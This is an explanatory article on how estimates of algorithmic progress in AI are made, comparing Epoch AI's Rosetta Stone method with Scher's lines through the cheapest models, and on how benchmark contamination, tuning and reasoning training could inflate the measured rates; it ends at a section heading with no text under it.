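# How benchmark contamination, benchmark tuning and reasoning training bias measures of algorithmic progress in AI

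## What algorithmic progress means and how it is measured

Algorithmic progress in AI is the reduction over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Researchers express the reduction as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, reaching the same performance takes a third as much compute as it did a year earlier. Published estimates range from about 3× to about 60× a year. The highest estimates are based on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to score and compare models.

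Two OpenAI models illustrate such an estimate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI compared GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small, freely downloadable model released in August 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but their scores differ widely on MMLU, a benchmark of some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns, Basart and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the benchmark, reports 43.9 per cent for the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored 25 or 26 per cent, about the same as random guessing among four options. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 85.3 per cent for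 gpt-oss-20b at the highest of three reasoning settings and 80.4 per cent at the lowest.

Among OpenAI's GPT models without reasoning training, MMLU scores rise with compute. To convert the 41-point gap into a rate, we can use this trend to estimate how much compute such a model would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, then divide by the compute gpt-oss-20b actually used. Over the five years between the two models, the resulting saving works out to 2× to 5× a year. These rates compound to a total saving of between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold, so even this simple comparison leaves the total uncertain by a factor of about 100.

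The equality of compute is itself an estimate, because OpenAI gives the time its chips ran, not the number of operations they performed. It reports 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of a peak of 10^15 operations a second, gpt-oss-20b's total of a little over 210,000 hours comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The hours may not include reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The model card lists them under pretraining, the first stage of training, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* mentions a later "high-compute RL stage".

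Better algorithms could explain much of the gap between the two scores, but four other things could explain part of it. Test questions may have leaked into the newer model's training data. OpenAI may have trained or tuned the model with this kind of test in mind. Reasoning training lets the model work at length before it answers, which shifts compute from training to use. If the model was distilled, meaning trained on a stronger model's outputs, the comparison leaves out the stronger model's compute.

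### Compute, performance and effective compute

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text using a very large collection of it. Post-training is all later training that prepares the model for use, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training until around September 2024, when developers found ways to scale up post-training usefully. Before then, researchers could leave post-training out of their estimates without much error. Few developers publish how much compute they now use for post-training, so most compute figures are still for pretraining.

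Researchers can measure performance by loss or by benchmark score. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Loss can be calculated for a model of any size, without exam questions. A benchmark score is closer to what users care about, but it has a floor and a ceiling. GPT-3's smaller versions score at the floor of MMLU, and by 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached 93 per cent. Epoch AI compared successive GPT generations and found that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score were close to their ceiling before GPT-5 came out. A long series of benchmark results therefore has to combine several tests.

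Effective compute measures gains from better methods and more hardware in the same unit. Suppose a new method lets a developer use 10^24 FLOP to reach a level of performance that took 3 × 10^24 with older methods. The developer's effective compute is then 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the actual compute multiplied by an efficiency gain of 3. This factor, the compute-equivalent gain, is how much training compute would have had to grow, with the old method, to give the same improvement. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied this measure to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training, would have needed to match o1. Compute-equivalent gains usually involve models that, like this larger GPT-4o, nobody has trained, so their accuracy depends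 on how well researchers can extrapolate from existing models.

The word "algorithmic" is imprecise here, because the definition counts any saving in compute, including savings from better data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists data quality and training techniques alongside algorithms, and Ho prefers the term "software progress". His reason is that a rate of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3's recipe about a million times more efficient than that of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the two designs do not look different enough to explain that. Ho adopts the researcher Beren Millidge's view that most of the gain comes from data. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic text, much of it aimed at the tasks on which they want their models to do well. He is not certain that better data fully explains the gain, because some studies that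 try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast rates. Counting data improvements as algorithmic progress affects benchmark-based estimates in particular, because data that resembles a test will raise the score and register as progress whether or not the model has improved at anything else.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" for two quantities. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. Frontier progress is how fast better algorithms and data raise the highest capability attainable with a given compute budget. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because this requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates for existing models. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how earlier methods would have performed with far more compute than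 anyone used. Researchers usually estimate this by training a family of small models with the same recipe and extrapolating.

The two rates can differ because a developer reproducing an existing capability can train on the outputs of the first model to achieve it, and knows from the start that it is attainable. These advantages reduce the resources needed to reach that capability, but don't necessarily make a new one possible.

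Catch-up progress determines how soon a capability spreads to developers with less compute. Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 3× a year, a tenfold reduction takes about two years; at 60× a year, it takes under seven months. Frontier progress is an input to forecasts of AI that speeds up AI research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that software gains alone could keep accelerating AI with hardware held constant. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Parker Whitfill divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, so an error in the first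 rate causes a proportional error in the result.

### A line through the cheapest models

Estimating algorithmic progress from existing models requires each model's training compute, capability and release date. In the more direct method, the researcher fixes a capability level, such as a score of 40 on some index, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps only those that used less compute than every earlier one. The researcher then plots the compute of the remaining models on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a straight line, whose slope is the rate of algorithmic progress. If the line falls by one order of magnitude a year, the rate is 10× per year and the compute requirement halves every 3.6 months. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), repeating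 it at many capability levels and combining the slopes.

The method assumes little about how capability depends on compute, but only a handful of models lie on each line. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched its performance with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points alone implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year. In the Epoch AI essay that gives this example, Ho sets such cases aside as outliers and uses the median across many lines. That helps, but the method still selects the model trained with the least compute at each date, so a model whose compute has been underestimated is more likely than others to end up on the line.

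The estimated rate of progress also depends on the performance level chosen as the threshold. In an early study, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 popular open-source image-recognition models and found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, the landmark system of 2012. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7× a year. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that estimates made this way can vary by around a factor of ten depending on the threshold. Early models can reach an easy threshold with modestly more compute, so the estimated gain from better algorithms is small. If the threshold is hard, those models might need an almost arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it, and algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

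### A model of capability and compute

The alternative is to write down how capability depends on compute and let the data fill in the numbers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this after first solving the problem of short-lived tests. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability number for each model. The scale has no natural unit, but it gives GPT-4 of March 2023 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. They then assumed that

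C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability on this scale, F is its training compute in FLOP, and log is the natural logarithm. The number k is the return to compute, the capability that a model gains when its compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. The number b is algorithmic quality. In practice b is whatever part of a model's capability the compute does not account for, so it takes in data as well as algorithms, and errors of measurement too.

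The yearly factor follows in a few lines. Hold capability fixed at C. In the first year a developer with algorithmic quality b needs compute F₀, where

log F₀ = (C − b) / k.

A year later quality has risen by Δb, and the developer needs only F₁, where

log F₁ = (C − b − Δb) / k.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives log F₀ − log F₁ = Δb/k, and therefore

F₀ / F₁ = exp(Δb/k).

This ratio is the rate of algorithmic progress. It does not depend on C, so the model implies the same yearly saving at every level of capability. If the budget F stays fixed, capability rises by Δb in the year. On a graph of capability against log compute, better methods shift a straight line, and one can measure the shift horizontally (less compute for the same capability) or vertically (more capability for the same compute). The equation therefore treats catch-up and frontier progress as the same shift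 measured in different units, and it cannot represent the ways the two can diverge in practice.

Ho and colleagues had to estimate k and Δb separately, which is difficult because developers increased compute and improved their methods over the same years. A simple fit to all models cannot easily separate the two effects. They therefore estimated k within families of models that share one recipe and differ mainly in size. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They then calculated b for every model and tracked its rise among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones. It rose by 0.297 a year, so their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability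 falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate of k comes from only twelve models by a single developer, and the estimated rate of progress is very sensitive to it. The LLaMA 2 family gives k = 0.20 and a rate of about 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and about 20×. A smaller k raises the estimated rate in two ways. It is in the denominator of an exponent, and it also attributes less of the observed rise in capability to compute, which leaves more for b. Across the three families, including statistical error, the estimates range from 1× to 50× a year. The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

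Another version of the statistical approach, in a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, assumes that algorithmic quality depends only on the date, as if all developers at a given time had equally good methods and data. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false. He reports Whitfill's argument that it could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth may be as much as nine times slower than estimated. The Rosetta Stone method avoids this problem because it gives each model its own algorithmic quality term, b.

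It does not avoid the assumption that k stays the same over time. Suppose instead that a new recipe raises the return to compute from k to k′. Repeating the subtraction above gives a saving of

F₀ / F₁ = F₁^((k′ − k)/k) × exp(Δb/k),

which grows with the amount of compute in use. The rate would then have no single value. It might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, and part of what looks like a stream of new ideas would come from running one good idea at a larger scale. Ho and colleagues name this as the most serious shortcoming of their approach; they lacked the data to test it in detail, and their estimate of 6× assumes that the rate is the same at every scale.

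## Estimates made from benchmark scores

### One line for each score

The highest published estimate, about 60× a year, comes from a study by Aaron Scher that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published on 24 December 2025. The study covers models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher took training compute figures from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages each model's scores on ten widely used benchmarks. He set thresholds five points apart on the index and, for each one, fitted a line through the models that reached it with the least training compute.

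The table gives the results for models with reasonably reliable compute estimates. The last column shows the slowest and fastest rates that Scher obtained by leaving out one model at a time. There is no line at 65 points because only one model qualified.

| Index score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute | With one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
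| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× | 8× to 33× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 9× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |
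| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2× | – |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× | – |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6× | – |

The rates range from about 2× to about 30,000× a year, so the overall figure depends on how one combines them. Scher averaged the slopes in orders of magnitude (powers of ten), using weights he chose by judgement. He gave the thresholds from 5 to 45 weights between 5 and 9, and excluded those from 50 up, where each line joins two models released less than two months apart, by giving them a weight of zero. The weighted mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60. At that rate the compute requirement halves every two months. The median of all twelve slopes is 1.21 orders of magnitude, or 16× a year, which halves the requirement about every three months.

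Much of the gap between 57× and 16× comes from the line for a single threshold, 45 points, which accounts for 30 per cent of the weighted total. Without it, the weighted mean falls to about 25×. The line covers less than seven months, during which the fitted compute requirement fell about 300-fold, a pace equivalent to 30,000× over a full year. It starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. Scher points out that algorithms did not become ten times more efficient in that week.

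Scher concluded from the leave-one-out checks that unusual models are not the main cause of the fast trend. The lowest rates support this conclusion. At eight of the nine thresholds to which he gave any weight, the rate stays at about 8× a year or more whichever model he drops, well above the 3× a year that Anson Ho and others found for pretraining alone in a 2024 paper. But at the 40-point threshold, dropping one model raises the rate from 17× to about 17,000× a year. The method is too sensitive to give a precise rate, although it can still provide good evidence that the rate is high.

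The twelve lines are also not fully independent. GPT-4 is the first model on four of them, because the data lack weaker early models with both a score and a compute estimate. The lines at 15, 20 and 25 points all end on the same day in July 2025, and those from 30 to 50 all end on the same day in September. One bad compute estimate can therefore change the slope of several lines. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200× a year, until Scher corrected the compute figures for a few small models, including Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B.

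He repeated the analysis with stricter and looser standards for compute estimates. With only the most reliable estimates, the weighted mean is 47× and the median is 13×. With every available estimate, the weighted mean is 55× and the median is 70×. The looser data include Grok 4, which used a great deal of compute and becomes the starting point at the top four thresholds. These thresholds count in the median but have no weight in the mean. At 50 points, the resulting rate is about 3 × 10^16 a year. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 50 instead of 49.9, the trend line at that threshold would have begun in February 2025 instead of July and would probably have been less steep.

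The index may also exaggerate the trend. It includes many recent benchmarks and agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Hardly anyone was training models for such tasks two years earlier. Scher accepts that this disadvantages older models, but replies that people's uses of AI have also changed. On that view, his rate describes progress on the tasks that mattered in late 2025. It doesn't measure how fast the compute needed for a fixed set of older abilities has fallen.

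Taking earlier studies into account, Scher estimates catch-up progress at 20× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×. A comparison of two of Alibaba's Qwen models fitted the faster trend of 60× rather than 16×, but the price of using models gave him a small reason to choose a lower estimate. In his data, the price per token (a word or part of a word) at a given index score fell by a median of 37× a year and a weighted mean of 82×. But newer models use more tokens per answer. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 work Scher cites, allowed for this and found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell only 5× to 10× a year.

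### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

The Rosetta Stone estimate of 6× a year uses a broader measure of capability. To put all their models and benchmarks on one scale, Ho and colleagues gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The researchers chose all the values together so that the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones.

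Scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same amount to every C and every D leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, a common-sense test about what a pronoun refers to, at D = 0 and α = 1. On WinoGrande, the equation predicts a score of 83 per cent for GPT-4 (C = 1.60) and 93 per cent for GPT-5 (C = 2.65). A large difference in capability makes only a small difference to scores on an easy test, so the estimate for a strong model has to come mostly from harder tests. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results link their tests. To get enough links, the researchers kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

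A single number leaves out some differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, though, the equation accounts for 71 per cent of the variation on average. On this scale, the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67). By the central estimate, roughly half of that rise came from algorithmic quality, b, and the rest from compute.

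How much of the rise belongs to compute depends on k, the return to compute. Let g be the yearly rise in capability among the leading models, and let r be the yearly rise in the logarithm of their training compute. Algorithmic quality is what remains after subtracting the contribution of compute:

Δb = g − kr.

The yearly saving in compute is then

exp(Δb/k) = exp(g/k − r).

The result depends on k only through g/k, but that term is in an exponent, so errors in k have a large effect. With g at 0.55, g/k is 2.75 for the LLaMA 2 family (k = 0.20) and 4.58 for LLaMA 3.1 (k = 0.12). Using the LLaMA 3.1 value makes the yearly saving about 6 times larger. Near the average k of 0.168, a 20 per cent error in k changes the yearly saving by roughly a factor of two. The researchers don't know why LLaMA 3.1 differs from the other two families.

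They also tried several alternatives. The value of k for the regression in the table follows from its published results.

| Method | k | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| k from LLaMA families; most capable models | 0.168 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from LLaMA families; models with the highest b | 0.168 | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models; most capable models | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
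| k from all models; models with the highest b | 0.22 | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
| Regression on compute and release date | about 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Lines through the cheapest models | not used | 10× | 2× to 400× |

The estimate of 9× keeps the same k but uses the models with the highest algorithmic quality, b, at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. Some of the most capable models used a lot of compute with fairly ordinary efficiency, so the two sets can improve at different rates. Choosing the highest b also favours models whose compute was underestimated, a weakness that Scher's lines share.

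Estimating k from all models provides far more data, but it attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. This raises k to 0.22 and lowers the rate to about 3× a year. Adding the release date to the regression attributes part of the improvement to time and raises the rate to 20×, equivalent to a k of about 0.12. The intervals around 3.5× and 20× don't overlap, though both results come from regressions across many models. Each interval covers only the statistical error within one method, not the uncertainty about which method is right. The researchers regard the regression on date as a rough check, because it also separates compute from methods poorly.

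The estimate in the last row of the table comes from essentially Scher's method. Ho and colleagues divided models into bands of capability 0.3 units wide and fitted a line to each band with at least three qualifying models. The ten bands gave rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×. They also compared models with about the same training compute. Capability among these models rose by a median of 0.4 units a year, against 0.3 in their main analysis, but individual results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6.

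They consider these direct comparisons less reliable than their main method, partly because so few models qualify. Scher finds this unconvincing because the main method takes k from only twelve models. He also objects that they exclude distilled models, although including those models gives a similar rate of about 5×. He had earlier complained that many of their capability scores were based on just two benchmarks, but this was a mistake, which he corrected.

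The two studies agree better than their headline figures suggest. The Rosetta Stone estimate rises from 6× to 10× if its statistical model is replaced with lines through the models that used the least training compute. The same method gives a median of 16× on Scher's data, and using his weighted mean instead raises that to 57×. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from median to weighted mean accounts for more than half the gap between 6× and 57×, although it adds no new data about models.

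### The dispute over what the scores measure

In the comments on Scher's analysis, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that the result was too high. He attributed this first to the inclusion of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that the developers of these two models used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. Shah expected that excluding the two models would lower the estimate to about the level of earlier work.

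Scher pointed out that the lines at 30, 35 and 40 points contain neither model and still give 17× to 26× a year. When he repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah acknowledged that his claim was wrong. He still thought the fall in the mean was large for the removal of two models, attributed it almost entirely to Grok 3, and therefore preferred the median. Looking again at the 25-point line, he also noticed the influence of EXAONE 4.0, a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) at the line's low-compute end.

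Scher and Shah also disagreed about the effect of models missing from the data. OpenAI, for example, has not published the training compute of o1. Scher thought that o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute, so including it would make the 45-point line less steep. Shah expected that leaving out proprietary models usually makes the measured rate too low. Both effects are possible, because omitting an efficient model makes a line too steep if the model belongs near the start and too shallow if it belongs near the end.

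Shah's criticism that the method is unreliable still holds after the exchange. The method keeps only models that used less compute than their predecessors, so it can never give a yearly factor below 1×. Even so, its results range from barely above 1× to many thousands, and they change with choices that shouldn't matter much. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but he argues that most of the results, including many of the low ones, still exceed the 3× a year he used to believe. The leave-one-out results support this.

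Shah thought 16× to 26× was a reasonable, or perhaps slightly high, estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls. He doubted that these rates measure catch-up progress in capability, and gave three reasons for thinking them too high for that purpose. Developers are more likely to have tuned later models to benchmarks. Test questions have had more time to leak into later models' training data, though he thought this was probably a minor factor. Later models are also more likely to have had reasoning training.

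Scher questioned the last of these. He argued that reasoning training is a better method and that an estimate should count it just as it would count the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Shah replied that the purpose of measuring catch-up progress is to learn what a given benefit costs. Training compute used to be a good guide to that cost, but a model that works at length on every answer moves part of the cost from training to use. Better data on training compute would not settle the disagreement, because it is about which costs the measure should include.

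None of the three objections applies to estimates based only on pretraining. Shah considers these estimates too low for catch-up progress because they miss gains from post-training and distillation. He agrees with Scher that 3× a year is too low.

The Rosetta Stone paper tests the first objection by comparing nine benchmarks on which at least one major AI developer had publicly reported results with ten on which none had. All dated from 2024 or later, to keep their difficulty similar. Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability separately from the two sets. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier. This difference is not statistically significant, because random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large (p-values between 0.10 and 0.37).

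That is only weak evidence against tuning. Nineteen benchmarks may be too few to detect a moderate effect, and a developer can report a result without having trained for the test. Training that prepares a model for exam questions in general could also raise scores on both sets, and its effect would then not show up in the comparison.

In the 2026 Epoch AI essay that compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. This counts all training compute, including post-training. He admits that the figure might change from day to day. Benchmark tuning makes him only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do show some ability beyond the tests. He doesn't know how to quantify the effect of tuning.

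Ho takes the agreement between different methods as evidence that algorithmic progress is severalfold a year or faster. But the methods share some weaknesses. Ho's team and Scher both combined estimates of training compute with benchmark scores, so both will have overestimated progress if newer models' scores are inflated.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher also made a forecast that could test his estimate. He started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and, by Epoch's estimate, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used to train a model scoring at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80 per cent interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah's central forecast was 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24.

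Shah's forecast implies a fall of about 13× in the year, close enough to Scher's 20× that Scher called the forecast quite likely. The central figures differ by a factor of only 1.6, which an ordinary error in one compute estimate could explain. They disagreed mainly about interpretation. Shah expected the quantity he forecast to fall faster than what he would call catch-up progress, for the reasons he had given. A correct forecast would therefore provide little evidence about how much of the fall came from tuning or longer answers.

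The deadline has passed, and nobody appears to have published a score for either forecast. Scoring them is difficult because the index has changed. Scher's data predate version 4.0. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the leading models scored about 50 on that version, compared with 73 on the previous one. According to VentureBeat, the new version dropped three well-known tests (MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench) and added others that resemble paid work.

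Artificial Analysis (2026) made further revisions in June 2026, upgrading three tests, removing one and giving agentic tasks more weight. In August, according to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on version 4.1.1, at 63. No model had reached 65 on that version with any amount of compute. Version 4.3 introduced a newer coding test and a new benchmark of automated office work, according to Artificial Analysis. The company's methodology page now describes version 5.0.1, which has nine tests.

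Sebastian Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of language models, warns that scores from different versions of the index can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Applying the threshold of 65 to a newer version would make both forecasts look too optimistic because the tests had become harder. The most reliable solution would be to run the ten original tests on the efficient small models of 2026. An easier one would be to use DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the current index as the new threshold. But the current index gives more weight to agentic work, for which developers have probably trained newer models more heavily. A small 2026 model could outscore DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the current index without matching it on the original tests, which would make the fall in compute look larger than it was.

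## How an inflated score becomes an overstated rate

Score inflation is the part of a benchmark score that comes from something other than the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, a leaked question can raise a model's score without making the model better at the subject. A rate of progress compares newer models with older ones, so inflation makes progress look faster only if the newer models' scores contain more of it.

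### The size of the bias

Let d be the inflation in a model's capability estimate, in the same units as C. The measured capability is then C + d. Ho and colleagues calculated algorithmic quality by subtracting the contribution of compute from measured capability, so any inflation ends up in their figure for b:

measured b = C + d − k log F = b + d.

Over a year, measured quality rises by Δb + Δd, where Δb is the real improvement and Δd is the growth in inflation. The measured yearly saving in compute is therefore

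exp((Δb + Δd)/k) = exp(Δb/k) × exp(Δd/k).

The true rate is exp(Δb/k), and exp(Δd/k) is the bias. If old and new models have the same inflation, Δd is zero and the measured rate is correct, however large the inflation is. The measured rate is too high if inflation grows with release date, and too low if it shrinks, perhaps because developers get better at removing test questions from training data.

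Lines fitted to the models that reach a threshold with the least compute have the same bias. A model reaches a threshold T when C + d = T, which requires log F = (T − d − b)/k. If d rises by Δd in a year, the required log F falls by an extra Δd/k, and the rate is again too high by a factor of exp(Δd/k).

In the Rosetta Stone estimate, k is 0.168 and measured quality rises by 0.297 a year, which gives a rate of exp(0.297/0.168), or 5.9× a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 0.1 of the 0.297 came from growth in score inflation. The real improvement would then be 0.197 a year, and the true rate would be exp(0.197/0.168), or 3.2× a year. Over two years, the measured compute saving would be about 34-fold and the true saving about 10-fold.

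The same inflation overstates the rate more when k is small. Capability then rises slowly with compute, so a small gain in capability corresponds to a large increase in compute. The table shows the factor by which the yearly rate would be overstated for three illustrative amounts of inflation.

| Yearly growth in inflation | k = 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | k = 0.168 (average) | k = 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
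| 0.05 units | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.52 |
| 0.10 units | 1.65 | 1.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.20 units | 2.72 | 3.29 | 5.29 |

A small k also produces the highest estimates of progress, so those estimates are the most sensitive to inflation.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find how much inflation would explain the disagreement between published rates. At k = 0.168, inflation growing by 0.12 units a year would turn a true rate of 3× into a measured 6×. Reaching Scher's median of 16× would take 0.28 units a year, and reaching his weighted mean of 57× would take 0.49. The measured capability of the leading models rose by only 0.55 units a year, so inflation would have to make up about half of that rise to produce the median and nine-tenths to produce the weighted mean. With k at 0.12, the requirements fall to 0.20 and 0.35 units a year, which are still large. Scher used a different index and different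 models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that inflated scores alone are unlikely to explain his results.

These calculations assume that inflation has not affected k itself. If the larger models in a family gained more from leaked questions than the smaller ones, capability would appear to rise faster with compute than it really does. The estimate of k would then be too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. Such differences are possible. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark built from newly published text, notes that overlap with test data does not affect every model's performance equally. It adds that inflated scores need not change the order of models on a leaderboard. The estimated rate can still be wrong when the order is unchanged, because newer models usually rank above older ones anyway and extra inflation in their scores can widen the gap.

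The value of k may also depend on the recipe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains vary greatly with scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms could be as small as 20-fold. At a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the study extrapolates a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs, an older neural network design, with transformers alone. If newer recipes have a higher k, a given inflation in a new model's score corresponds to less compute than the table implies.

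### Five points near the ceiling

Percentage points of inflation do not convert into units of capability at a fixed rate. Solving the Rosetta Stone equation for capability gives

C = D + (1/α) × log(s / (1 − s)),

where s is the score as a fraction, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The logarithm is the log-odds of a correct answer. A rise from 50 to 55 per cent increases the log-odds by 0.20, whereas a rise from 90 to 95 per cent increases them by 0.75. Both are five points, but going from 50 to 55 per cent removes a tenth of a model's wrong answers, and going from 90 to 95 removes half of them.

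On a benchmark with α = 1, such as WinoGrande, five extra points near the ceiling therefore add 0.75 units to measured capability. That is more than the 0.68-unit difference between GPT-4 and o1 in o1's high reasoning setting. If a researcher used only this benchmark and the five points of inflation appeared within a year, the measured rate would be about 85 times too high. Five points of inflation in the middle of the scale would make it 3.3 times too high.

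The problem is much smaller when a model also has results on harder tests. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities by minimising squared errors in the scores, not in the log-odds. Near the ceiling, even a large change in capability barely alters the predicted score, so such a score has little influence on the fit.

If a model scores 50 per cent on nine benchmarks and 90 per cent on a tenth, all with α = 1 and fixed difficulty, raising the tenth score to 95 per cent adds only 0.008 units to the model's fitted capability. Raising one of the other nine from 50 to 55 per cent adds about 0.02 units. The ceiling effect is therefore most serious in studies of a single benchmark, or for models tested only on easy benchmarks.

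Some benchmarks contain flawed questions that keep even an excellent model below 100 per cent. If the real ceiling is 95 per cent, a rise from 85 to 90 per cent halves the remaining distance and should count as a gain of 0.75 in log-odds. A curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent gives a gain of only 0.46. Real improvement near the ceiling then looks smaller than it is, which partly offsets any inflation.

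Averaging over many benchmarks dilutes inflation confined to one of them. On an index that averages ten tests, five extra points on one test add half a point. This is usually negligible, although half a point would have taken Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 49.9 to above Scher's threshold of 50. The dilution is weaker for models with few results. For a model with four results, the minimum in the Rosetta Stone data, five extra points on one test would add about 0.05 units if all four scores were near 50 per cent and α were 1.

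Averaging across benchmarks does not remove inflation that affects most of them. Ho and colleagues repeated their fit 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The median rise in capability among leading models was 0.54 units a year, with 95 per cent of results between 0.43 and 0.64, close to the 0.55 they found with all the benchmarks. This is good evidence that a few inflated benchmarks are not driving the trend. But inflation common to most benchmarks would remain whichever ones were left out.

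### Why the cheapest models are often outliers

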